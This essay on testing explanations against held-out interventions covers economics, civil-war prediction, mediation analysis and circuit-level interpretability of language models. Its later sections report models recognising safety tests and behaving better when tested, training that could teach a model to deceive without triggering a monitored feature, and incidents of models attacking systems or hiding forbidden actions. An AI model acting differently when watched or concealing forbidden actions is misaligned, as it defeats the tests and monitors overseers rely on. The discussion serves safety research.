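Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, paid poor rural families if their children attended school on at least 85% of days. The payments, together with some health and nutrition aid, averaged $55 a month, about a quarter of a family's income. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006) examines whether a model could predict the effect of the payments without data from any family that had received them. Wolpin and Todd fitted the model to families in the control villages, and to families in the other villages before the payments started.

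Since nobody in these data had received a subsidy, the researchers relied on differences in children's wages. In the simplest version of the model, a family sends a child to school if v + s > w, where v is the value the family places on schooling, s is the subsidy and w is the wage the child gives up by attending. Only the difference w − s matters, so a subsidy of 100 pesos has the same effect as a wage that is 100 pesos lower. A researcher who knows how attendance varies with wages can therefore predict the effect of a subsidy.

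In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child will study, work or stay at home, taking later years into account. Households are of three types, with different preferences and earning power. The model fitted its own data well but not perfectly. For instance, it overstated the wages of working girls by 28% and predicted an 11.8% drop in boys' attendance between the ages of 11 and 12, when the actual drop was 9.2%. Its predictions of the subsidy's effect were still close to the experimental results.

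The comparison assumes that families in the control villages did not expect to join the programme later. If they had, some might have kept children in school in preparation. Todd and Wolpin think this unlikely, because administrators took care not to tell these families about the programme, and because the model fitted 1998 about as well as 1997, when nobody could have anticipated the programme.

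Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, studied the same programme with a rival model, which they fitted partly to families that received the payments. According to Todd and Wolpin's account of an early version, this allowed a peso of subsidy to affect schooling differently from a peso that a child earns. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago could therefore check whether the two pesos are equivalent, which Todd and Wolpin had to assume, but because they had used the experimental results to fit the model, they could no longer use them as a held-out test of its predictions.

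### Significant causes that predict poorly

Political scientists have reported many statistically significant causes of civil war. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) compared the statistical significance of each variable in two of the most influential models with how much it helped to predict wars. They found that significance was a misleading guide to predictive value and that the models predicted poorly where wars would begin. They concluded that without tests on new data, the field would not get far beyond naming national income per person and population as the major causes.

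A cause can be highly statistically significant and nearly useless for prediction. In an invented example, half of 6,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) are in mountainous countries. Wars begin in 2% of the mountainous country-years and 1% of the others, which makes 60 wars against 30. A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 700 samples. But someone who forecasts war in every mountainous country-year will be right 60 times, raise 2,940 false alarms and miss 30 wars.

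This failure shows that a government would gain little by acting on this factor alone, though mountains may still double the risk of war while other factors decide when one starts. Radean and Beger (2025), in *Not so average after all*, extend the warning to average effects, which can mislead a policymaker when effects vary widely between cases.

The study of civil wars also tests something different from McFadden's. Predicting wars in data held out of the fit, under broadly the same conditions, does not show what would happen if somebody changed one of the causes. A variable could forecast wars very well without affecting them, just as a falling barometer forecasts a storm without causing it.

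### Must an explanation predict?

Some researchers think theories should normally be expected to predict. Blair, Blattman and Hartman write in *Predicting Local Violence* that "good theories generalize", and add that prediction can also reveal puzzles for theorists where existing models explain little. Ward et al. (2013), in *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction*, want more forecasting in conflict research, partly because it guards against overfitting. They also defend a well-known article on civil war by James Fearon and David Laitin, which a newspaper column had used as proof that political scientists forecast badly. They reply that the article was not about forecasting.

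Others deny that a good explanation has to forecast well. The philosopher Roy Bhaskar argued in the 1970s that societies are open systems, in which many mechanisms operate at once and nobody can isolate one of them. A true account of one mechanism may then forecast badly because others interfere. Geologists understand why earthquakes happen along faults, but they can't predict when one will strike. Several theories of war similarly explain which countries are at risk but attribute the timing to chance or outside shocks. Van der Maat (2018) complains that this leads to the "deeply unsatisfactory" conclusion that civil war will eventually occur wherever it can.

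Forecasting can also succeed without any explanation. Lucas noted that economic forecasters predicted more accurately when they shifted an equation's constant to cancel its recent errors. This adjustment did not explain why the errors had occurred.

Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, separate two choices that people in this dispute tend to merge. A study can focus on the effects of particular causes or on predicting outcomes, and it can deal with present conditions or with conditions that change. In their terms, a descriptive study examines particular factors under present conditions, and an explanatory study estimates what a change in those factors would do. A predictive study forecasts outcomes under present conditions. An integrative study uses causal claims to forecast outcomes after a change. Integrative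 studies are rarer, and Hofman and colleagues want more of them. By these definitions, LaLonde tested explanatory methods, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke tested predictions, and McFadden's forecast and the Mexican study were integrative.

The distinction also limits when researchers can blame a failed prediction on an open system. Todd and Wolpin didn't have to forecast the harvest or other influences on school attendance in a particular village. They had to predict the difference between two randomly chosen groups of villages, which such influences affect about equally. So an open system is a good reason for failing to forecast an outcome, but a poor one for failing to predict the average effect of an intervention in a large randomised experiment. Researchers on civil war cannot run such an experiment, and although they may be right that other forces hide a real mechanism, someone with a false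 theory could say the same.

### When rival models pass the same test

How much a successful prediction supports an explanation depends on what the rivals predicted. For two explanations A and B, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of A against B after the test = odds before the test × P(result | A) / P(result | B).

If explanations A and B both gave the result an 80% chance, the result doesn't change the odds between them, however surprising it was to everyone else. If A gave it 80% and B 10%, the odds in favour of A rise eightfold. McFadden's successful forecast of about 6% counted heavily against the official forecast of 15%, but not against another model that would have predicted about the same as his.

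Predictions under unchanged conditions often do little to distinguish rival models. Todd and Wolpin describe an earlier study in which Michael Keane and Wolpin fitted a model of career choice to men aged 16 to 26 and used it to forecast the choices of men aged 27 to 44. Their model, which assumed that people make forward-looking decisions, did better than a purely statistical one for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar jobs. Careers change with age in regular ways, so any model that includes those trends will forecast fairly well, whether or not it is right about how people decide.

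Models can differ more in accuracy when they forecast the effects of a change in the rules. In 1982, an American firm offered a bonus to older workers who retired. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise used data from before the offer to forecast how many would leave. A model in which workers weigh their future pay and pensions did better than a standard statistical model. The offer gave workers a new incentive, so a model that captured only past retirement patterns was at a disadvantage.

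Correctly predicting the effect of a held-out intervention may not rule out important rival explanations. PROGRESA's payments made families richer and also rewarded them for sending children to school. Attendance could rise for either reason, so someone could correctly predict a rise while being wrong about its cause. An exact prediction of the size of the effect is more informative, but a payment without the attendance condition would separate the two explanations better. Todd and Wolpin simulated such a payment with their model, but the experiment did not include one, so their success in predicting the effect of the real subsidy supports the simulated result only indirectly.

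The length of the test also matters. In the invented economy with 6% inflation, an economist who believes in a permanent trade-off and one who believes that only unexpected inflation raises output can both predict the first year correctly. Their forecasts differ only after firms come to expect the higher inflation, so a one-year test is too short to distinguish between the two theories.

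## Testing accounts of a network on interventions they were not fitted to

Interpretability researchers usually validate a circuit with the same kind of intervention they used to find it, even though they can make a held-out intervention in seconds.

### How researchers usually validate a circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the common workflow. Researchers write a set of prompts for a task and choose a score, such as the logit difference. For each connection in the model, they measure or estimate how much the score changes when they ablate it, and average this over the prompts. They then keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. A common formula is

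faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m(G) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score when only the circuit C is left intact, and m(∅) is the score when every component is ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit scores the same as the full model, and 0 means it scores no better than the fully ablated model. Many researchers also score the complement, which is everything outside the circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025) treats this as a test of necessity, since the complement should fail at the task if the circuit is needed.

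Researchers often measure faithfulness on held-out prompts, which guards against overfitting to particular names. But the test is still in-sample in a more important way, because the new prompts come from the same templates and the edit is the same. If researchers choose connections because ablating them hurts the score, we should expect the score to hold up when they ablate everything else. In the workflow that Rai and colleagues describe, the test prompts even help to set the circuit's size. If researchers enlarge a circuit until it reaches 80% faithfulness, they can't then use the 80% as evidence for the circuit.

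Rai and colleagues show that a high faithfulness score may reveal little about a circuit. They found one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition and another for remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. When they ran the search on an equal mixture of the two tasks, it returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Only 28% of its connections belonged to both original circuits, and nearly all the rest belonged to just one. Someone who mistook the mixture for a single task would have reported a faithful circuit for it.

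More precise measurement does not solve this problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that stay valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they like. On the indirect-object task, restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of GPT-2 small's behaviour and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2%, each with a margin of about half a percentage point. These estimates are precise, but they barely distinguish a three-head account from a 13-head one. Asiaee says that the method estimates a chosen score and cannot establish that a circuit captures the causal structure.

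### A held-out test for the indirect-object circuit

To test Wang and colleagues' account properly, a researcher would first fix the circuit, the role of each head and the predictions, then change one thing at a time.

Prompts are the easiest thing to change, provided that the sentences differ in form and not just in their names. For example, given "When Mary, John and Anna went to the store, John and Anna gave a drink to", the proposed procedure discards both repeated names and outputs "Mary", so the name movers should attend mostly to Mary. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test when they mentioned Mary a second time.

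Rai and colleagues varied the task more widely. They wrote seven versions that differed in the number of people, the sentence structure or the kind of name, found a circuit for each, and tested it on related versions. Of the seven pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small, six transferred in only one direction and one in neither. They found these circuits by automated search, so the result does not directly refute the account with 26 heads, but it gives a reason to doubt that one circuit covers the whole task.

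Next, the researcher can change the type of edit. Mean ablation and patching from sentences with three unrelated names both remove the information about which name is repeated. A harder test inserts false information. The researcher runs the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", records the output of the four heads that steer the name movers, and patches it into the model's run on the original sentence, where John is the repeated name. If these heads indicate which name to avoid, the model should now favour "John". If they only keep the name movers working, it should still favour "Mary". Ablation alone would not separate these explanations, because removing the heads could hurt performance under either one.

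The researcher can then edit components or measure quantities that nobody used to choose the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to state where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and which should not. For example, weakening the heads that detect repetition should make the name movers attend more to John, but they should still copy whichever name they attend to. If they also copy less reliably, the account is wrong about which heads do what, even if the logit difference falls by the expected amount. The account yields no predictions about the later MLPs, although they are essential to the behaviour, and the researcher should record this as a gap. Redundancy also makes the size of an effect hard to predict, as the tiny loss from removing all three name movers showed.

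Finally, the researcher can test the account on a different model by finding the corresponding heads with a rule, such as "late heads that raise the logit of the name they attend to", and predicting the effects of editing them. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm can stay much the same across training and model size while different components carry it out. A claim about the algorithm may therefore hold in the new model even if a claim about particular heads does not.

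The same problem arises outside language models. *FlyHack* (2026) examines a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose connections follow a map of real neurons. Circuits still differed between trained versions of the model. *FlyHack* recommends that a claim name the model family, the intervention, the way the circuit is represented and the trained network for which it holds.

There is no agreed way to score such a test. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, notes that researchers have no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. It suggests a measure like R², the share of variance that a regression explains. For held-out edits, one version would be

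R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is the actual change in the logit difference after edit i, ŷᵢ is the change that the account predicts, and bᵢ is the prediction of a simple baseline, such as the average effect of earlier edits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three edits lower the logit difference by 3, 0.5 and −0.5. The account predicts 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the baseline predicts 1 each time. The squared errors add up to 0.5 for the account and 6.5 for the baseline, so R² is 0.92. An account that does no better than the baseline scores zero, however faithful its circuit was on the original prompts.

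Researchers also have to decide how many prompts to run. He et al. show that a small pilot can predict how much testing a claim about mechanism will need, so researchers can register that amount along with the claim.

### Causal scrubbing and the tests of 2024

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing to make circuit tests stricter. The method starts from a hypothesis about which components matter and what information each one carries. If the hypothesis is right, replacing a component's activation with one that carries the same information should not affect the result.

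Suppose a name mover's output carries only the name that is left after the repeated one is discarded. A researcher can then replace it with the output from "After Mary and Tom left the office, Tom handed a letter to", because Mary is the name left there too. For components that supposedly don't matter, the replacement can come from any sentence. The researcher makes all the permitted replacements together and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

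The edits follow from the explanation, so this is a more direct test than checking whether a set of heads is sufficient. But a vague hypothesis can pass easily. If someone claims that every component carries all the information in the sentence, the only permitted replacement comes from an identical sentence, so performance is perfect. Researchers can also revise a hypothesis until it passes.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

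- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that researchers have added to the circuit.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from networks that people had built to contain a known circuit, and both passed all three tests. Of the four circuits in trained networks, one passed two tests and another passed one. The other two, the indirect-object circuit and a GPT-2 circuit for comparing years, failed all three.

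These are demanding standards, and the indirect-object circuit did much better when compared with random circuits. It was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it is not arbitrary. But it is not exact, because Shi and colleagues could remove about a fifth of its connections with little effect on faithfulness.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no difference, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. They also kept the original prompts and experimental set-up, so passing would not show that a circuit generalises beyond them.

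### How well circuits carry over

The best recent evidence on generalisation comes from the full study by Rai and colleagues, which covers four tasks and three models. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of related task versions, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. They transferred in both directions for all nine pairs that involved continuing a repeated sequence, so some circuits do generalise.

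A transfer counted as a failure if the loss exceeded sampling noise, so some of these losses may be small, but others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. Transfer in one direction may mean that one mechanism contains the other, or the search may have picked different parts of a single mechanism, as Makou and colleagues found for rare and common words. Their transfer experiment would help decide between these explanations.

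A circuit may fail to transfer because the model can't do the new task. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares sums in a format that models handle well with the same sums in three verbal formats. Where the circuit did not carry over, neither did the ability. Circuits also predicted which individual problems a model would solve, at least as well as probes trained on thousands of examples. The study extends *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), which used the stability of a model's circuits to characterise its overall generalisation. These are successes of the right kind, because the circuit in one format predicts performance in another. The failures to transfer that Rai and colleagues found are stronger evidence against the claim that a task has one circuit, because they tested only tasks that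 each model did reasonably well.

### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposed a complete procedure in 2026 that joins preregistration to held-out tests. It has three stages:

1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on models that played no part in developing it.
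2. **Intervene.** Change the supposed mechanism directly, with controls, and check how the effect varies with the size of the change.
3. **Validate.** Test the claim outside the original conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a small, early kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running internal state. The claim concerned dimensions of this state that do not vary with the input. On 300 fresh models, the blind prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97, meaning it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 97% of the time. At the preregistered threshold, 97.8% of the cases it flagged were positive, and it found 92.0% of all positive cases. Direct edits to the hypothesised mechanism broke it in all 393 trials. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

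Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. This may be the most reassuring result, because it shows that the procedure can reject ideas a researcher thought worth testing. But Elman networks are tiny, and nobody can train 300 copies of a leading language model to test one claim. Researchers who study a single large model could still use the second stage, and could apply the other two stages to new prompts and fine-tuned versions of the model.

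### Is looking inside better than asking?

An explanation can predict new cases and still add nothing to what people could learn without looking inside the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues point out in *Pando* that a tool may seem to reveal a hidden rule that people could have learned by asking the model. They built a benchmark that separates information obtained from the model's internals from information obtained by asking it.

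Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might decide whether to recommend buying a car based on its price and colour. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of ten facts in the prompt. The researchers trained some models to explain the true rule and some to give a confident but false explanation, and gave the rest no training in explanation. They then gave another language model ten decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had it infer the rule. A further model applied the inferred rule to 90 new cases.

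| Information besides the ten decisions | Accuracy, no trained explanation | Accuracy, true explanation | Accuracy, false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

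Gradients and relevance patching were the only internal tools that reliably helped. Gradients measure how much a small change in each part of the prompt would affect the decision, and relevance patching refines this idea. When the model's own explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool.

Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools were measuring. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores. It added only 2% for logit lens scores, while the identity of the fact accounted for 47%. The logit lens, which translates activations at each layer into likely words, showed that the model had represented a car's colour, for instance, but not whether colour affected the decision.

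Even the gains from gradients are smaller than they look. A simple program with no access to the model's internals took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten decisions. It was right 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of the time in the three conditions, though it had the advantage of a built-in assumption that the rule was a tree, which was correct. With false explanations, it was within 0.2 percentage points of relevance patching. For rules that used four facts, every method was right at most about 60% of the time, although relevance patching was still much better at identifying the relevant facts.

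Pando tests predictions for new inputs, not new edits, and its rules are simpler than most behaviour that people want to explain. Still, it is a favourable setting for interpretability tools because a short rule definitely exists. Anyone who claims that a circuit improves our understanding of a model should compare the circuit with asking the model and with a simple program given only the model's answers.

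### Edits that no input produces

A new kind of edit tests an account more strictly, but it can also put the network in a state that no input would produce. Setting a head's activation to zero may give later layers a value they never received in training. An average of the activations for "Mary", "John" and many other names may not correspond to any name. If the output then collapses, the head may have been essential, or the strange value may have disrupted the later layers.

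Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song. When researchers destroyed the region permanently, the birds lost their song but later recovered it. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that normally received signals from the silenced one. A network with fixed parameters has no time to recover, so ablating a component is more like the sudden silencing.

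Replacing an activation with one from a real prompt is safer, but the combination of activations may still be unnatural. When Shi and colleagues did this with the indirect-object circuit, replacing every activation in the model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This may be because a model with every activation replaced is processing another prompt, whereas a partial replacement mixes two prompts. The pattern disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

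Whether an account passes a test can also depend on the strength of the edit. Asiaee reduced a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. To compare it with the original, he swapped some of the retained units' activations with those from another image. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time, and even one that kept units at random agreed 95% of the time. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69% for the best network and 52% for the random one. The stronger swaps separate good reductions from random ones more clearly, but they take the network further from normal operation.

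Researchers can reduce the problem by checking how far the edited activations lie from normal ones, by weakening a signal gradually, and by looking for a change to the prompt that has the same effect. None of these is a complete safeguard, because an edit can also work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as in the subspace-patching illusions. Some claims, though, are about the unusual state itself. The sign-error study tested whether an edit would change the sign, so it had to examine the model in its edited state.

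### When the Lucas critique returns

The Lucas critique does not apply while a network's parameters stay fixed, but retraining changes the parameters on which an explanation rests.

Even ordinary training can change a network's mechanism without anyone noticing. He and colleagues found that a network can switch back and forth between mechanisms during a single training run while its accuracy stays the same. A developer who updates a model and sees the same test scores therefore can't assume that the model still uses the circuit identified before the update.

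The Lucas critique applies most directly when developers train a model against an explanation of its behaviour. Suppose they discover a feature that is active when a model deceives people, and then penalise the model in training whenever the feature is active. Training may remove the deception, but it may also produce a model that deceives without activating the feature. In that case, the relationship between the feature and deception was real before training, as the relationship between inflation and output was, and it failed because developers tried to exploit it. To find out whether the deception is gone, researchers would have to predict how the retrained model will behave and test that prediction without relying on the feature.

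A similar failure can happen without retraining if a model responds differently to tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was unexpectedly 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The prompts contained clues that they were tests, and conclusions from such prompts may fail in ordinary use, where the clues are absent.

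### Does a useful tool need a true explanation?

*A Pragmatic Vision*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, uses the Sonnet case to argue that partial understanding can be enough. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now recommends starting with a practical problem, choosing a measurable "proxy task" that tracks progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. Sonnet's direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than directions from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years on.

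The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the autoencoders' approximation error without knowing what a given error meant for understanding a model. It learned more from testing the concrete prediction that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

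Critics reply that understanding a model and improving a metric are different goals, and that researchers tend to end up pursuing the metric. Research on internals takes a lot of resources, and if it must outperform less demanding methods at every stage, the projects that survive may be those that improve a metric without explaining anything. This is a real risk, but the pragmatic programme leaves room for explanations. It accepts any falsifiable prediction from a mechanism as a proxy task, including predicting what an intervention will do, which is very close to a held-out intervention test.

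The Sonnet case also depends on a true explanation, though only of what the researchers' edit did and not of how the whole model worked. The 8% figure is informative only if subtracting the direction made the model less aware of being tested. If the edit damaged the model's judgement in some other way, the misaligned behaviour would be a side effect. Google DeepMind's team names this as a core difficulty.

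The same issue arises with natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents that used the autoencoders also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

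Critics object that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and that the describing model may add things the activation does not contain. An auditor can accept these limitations when using a description as a lead to check with independent methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their findings, but a description cited as proof of what the model was thinking has to be true.

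Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus less on fully explaining networks and more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need other ways to monitor them. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

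In the update, Lindsey also wants the team to find the root causes of incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. A correlation can be enough for a monitor, which can work if its signal reliably accompanies bad behaviour in the conditions where people use it, and researchers can test this without knowing the mechanism. But an explanation of why a model attacked a system is a causal claim, and developers who act on a false one may change the wrong part of the training.

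## What must be assumed before a mechanism counts as a cause

A randomised experiment can show that a cause has an effect without showing how the effect comes about. To find out how, social scientists often study a mediator, a variable that the cause changes and that then changes the outcome. Claims about circuits have the same form, because a circuit supposedly carries the effect of a prompt to the model's answer. Political scientists have worked out what a researcher must assume to claim that a variable is a mediator. Researchers who can edit a network can drop some of these assumptions but not all.

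### Direct and indirect effects

Brader, Valentino and Suhay ran an experiment in which people read a news story about either a white or a Latino immigrant. They concluded that the story about the Latino immigrant made readers more anxious, and that this anxiety increased their opposition to immigration. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) use a simplified version in which people read either a negative story about immigration (T = 1) or an unrelated story (T = 0).

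Let M_i(t) be how anxious person i would be after story t, and let Y_i(t, m) be how strongly that person would oppose immigration after story t with anxiety level m. Then

total effect τ_i = Y_i(1, M_i(1)) − Y_i(0, M_i(0)),

indirect effect δ_i(t) = Y_i(t, M_i(1)) − Y_i(t, M_i(0)),

direct effect ζ_i(t) = Y_i(1, M_i(t)) − Y_i(0, M_i(t)).

The indirect effect, δ_i(t), is the change in a person's outcome when the story stays the same and only their anxiety changes, from its level after the unrelated story to its level after the immigration story. The direct effect, ζ_i(t), is the change in the outcome when anxiety stays the same and the story changes. The two add up to the total effect, τ_i, if the researcher takes one with t = 1 and the other with t = 0, as in τ_i = δ_i(1) + ζ_i(0).

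The trouble is the term Y_i(1, M_i(0)). It stands for the opinion of someone who has read the immigration story but is only as anxious as the unrelated story would have left them. Nobody is ever in that state, so researchers have to infer the value from other people. They can do so under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts:

- Among people with the same recorded background, which story someone reads has nothing to do with how they would respond to either one.
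- Among people with the same background who read the same story, how anxious someone becomes has nothing to do with what they would think at any given level of anxiety.

Assigning the stories at random guarantees only the first part of the assumption. The story also must not affect the background characteristics. If the story changes people's beliefs about the cost of immigration, and those beliefs affect both anxiety and opinion, the assumption fails even if the researchers measured the beliefs.

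### A hidden common cause

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people are fearful by temperament and that nobody has recorded which half. After the unrelated story, 50% of fearful people and 10% of the others are anxious. After the immigration story, 90% and 50% are. The immigration story also raises opposition from 70% to 80% among fearful people and from 30% to 40% among the others, but anxiety itself has no effect on anyone's opinion. Two groups of 200 people would then give these results:

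| Story | Anxious people | Opposed among the anxious | Calm people | Opposed among the calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 60 | 38 (63%) | 140 | 62 (44%) |
| Immigration | 140 | 92 (66%) | 60 | 28 (47%) |

In both groups, anxious people are 19 percentage points more likely to oppose immigration. The story raises the share of anxious people by 40 percentage points. A standard analysis multiplies these figures and attributes 7.6 points of the story's 10-point effect to anxiety, although the true indirect effect is zero.

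Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warned psychologists that even experiments cannot overcome some of the threats to conclusions about mediators. An obvious remedy is to run another experiment that assigns anxiety at random, but Imai and colleagues show that this isn't enough. Here is their numerical example in terms of the immigration study, with anxiety and opposition each either 0 or 1:

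| Share of people | Effect of the story on anxiety | Effect of anxiety on opposition | Effect of the story through anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 30% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 30% | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

One experiment would show that the story raises anxiety on average, and the other that anxiety raises opposition on average. The story still lowers opposition through anxiety, because the people it makes anxious become less opposed when anxious.

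No data can show that sequential ignorability holds, so Imai and colleagues calculate how large a violation would change a conclusion. In the original immigration study, the estimated indirect effect falls to zero if the unrecorded influences on anxiety and on opinion have a correlation of 0.43. They also studied whether sitting members of the US House of Representatives win votes by deterring strong challengers. For Republicans, the estimated benefit was almost the same in 1976 and 1980 (1.25 and 1.27 percentage points). But a correlation of −0.20 would reverse the sign of the 1980 estimate, while reversing the 1976 estimate would take a correlation of −0.39, which makes the 1976 estimate more trustworthy.

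### Mediation inside a network

Vig and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit that work with popularising causal methods in interpretability and count any component of a network as a possible mediator. The treatment is a change in the prompt, M is a component's activation, and Y is a score such as the logit difference.

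Suppose that in the indirect-object task a researcher takes one head's output from the sentence in which Mary gives the drink and patches it into the sentence in which John does. The resulting score is Y(0, M(1)), which nobody can observe in a person. Activation patching therefore measures the indirect effect on a single prompt. It needs no assumption about hidden common causes, because the researcher sets the activation, so nothing like a fearful temperament can affect both the activation and the output. The researcher can also measure the whole indirect effect for each prompt, so the averages in the second table are no longer a problem.

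Imai and colleagues describe a similar procedure for people, the crossover design. Researchers first observe the mediator and the outcome under one treatment, then switch the treatment but hold the mediator at its earlier value. Levitt and Wolfram came close to this by studying elections in which the same two candidates faced each other twice. The challenger's quality stayed roughly the same, but one candidate had become the incumbent. The design only works if the first election doesn't affect the second, which is doubtful because voters remember the first. In a network with fixed parameters, an earlier run doesn't affect a later one unless someone puts information from it in the prompt.

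Another assumption, consistency, is that a mediator's effect does not depend on how it came to have its value. A writing task meant to make people anxious may also make them angry, so its effect can differ from that of anxiety caused by a news story. In a network, the same activations have the same effect wherever they came from, but this is not necessarily true of the concept a researcher takes them to represent. To change "the model's knowledge that John is the repeated name", a researcher must first decide which activations represent it, and running the experiment will not correct a wrong choice.

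### Two causes that hide each other

Suppose part of a network computes y = max(a, b), and a and b are both 1, so y is 1. If a researcher sets only a or only b to 0, y is still 1. A study that removes one component at a time will therefore find no cause, although removing both lowers y to 0.

The table compares this with two other ways of combining a and b.

| Intervention | Change in max(a, b) | Change in min(a, b) | Change in a + b |
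|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 1, set a to 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both at 0, set a to 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Both at 1, set both to 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If a treatment raises both a and b from 0 to 1, its total effect on max(a, b) is 1. The indirect effect through a is 1 if the researcher raises only a with the treatment off, but 0 if they return only a to 0 with the treatment on. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that under the definitions Vig and colleagues used, the direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to sum to the total effect only in linear models. Neural networks are not linear, so the percentage of an effect that a component "explains" may have no clear meaning.

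Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends removing components where they are active and also inserting them where they are inactive. In y = max(a, b), inserting a and b separately reveals that both are causes. But the two tests would still miss some causes in y = max(min(a, b), c). When all three are 1, removing a changes nothing because c is enough. When all three are 0, inserting a changes nothing because b is missing. The researcher has to find c, remove it, and then test a and b again.

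Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 sets of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the set already found.

Neuroscientists have used combined interventions to resolve this kind of question. In mice waiting to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a motor area are active in a pattern that predicts the movement. According to Hu and colleagues, when researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the wait ended. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

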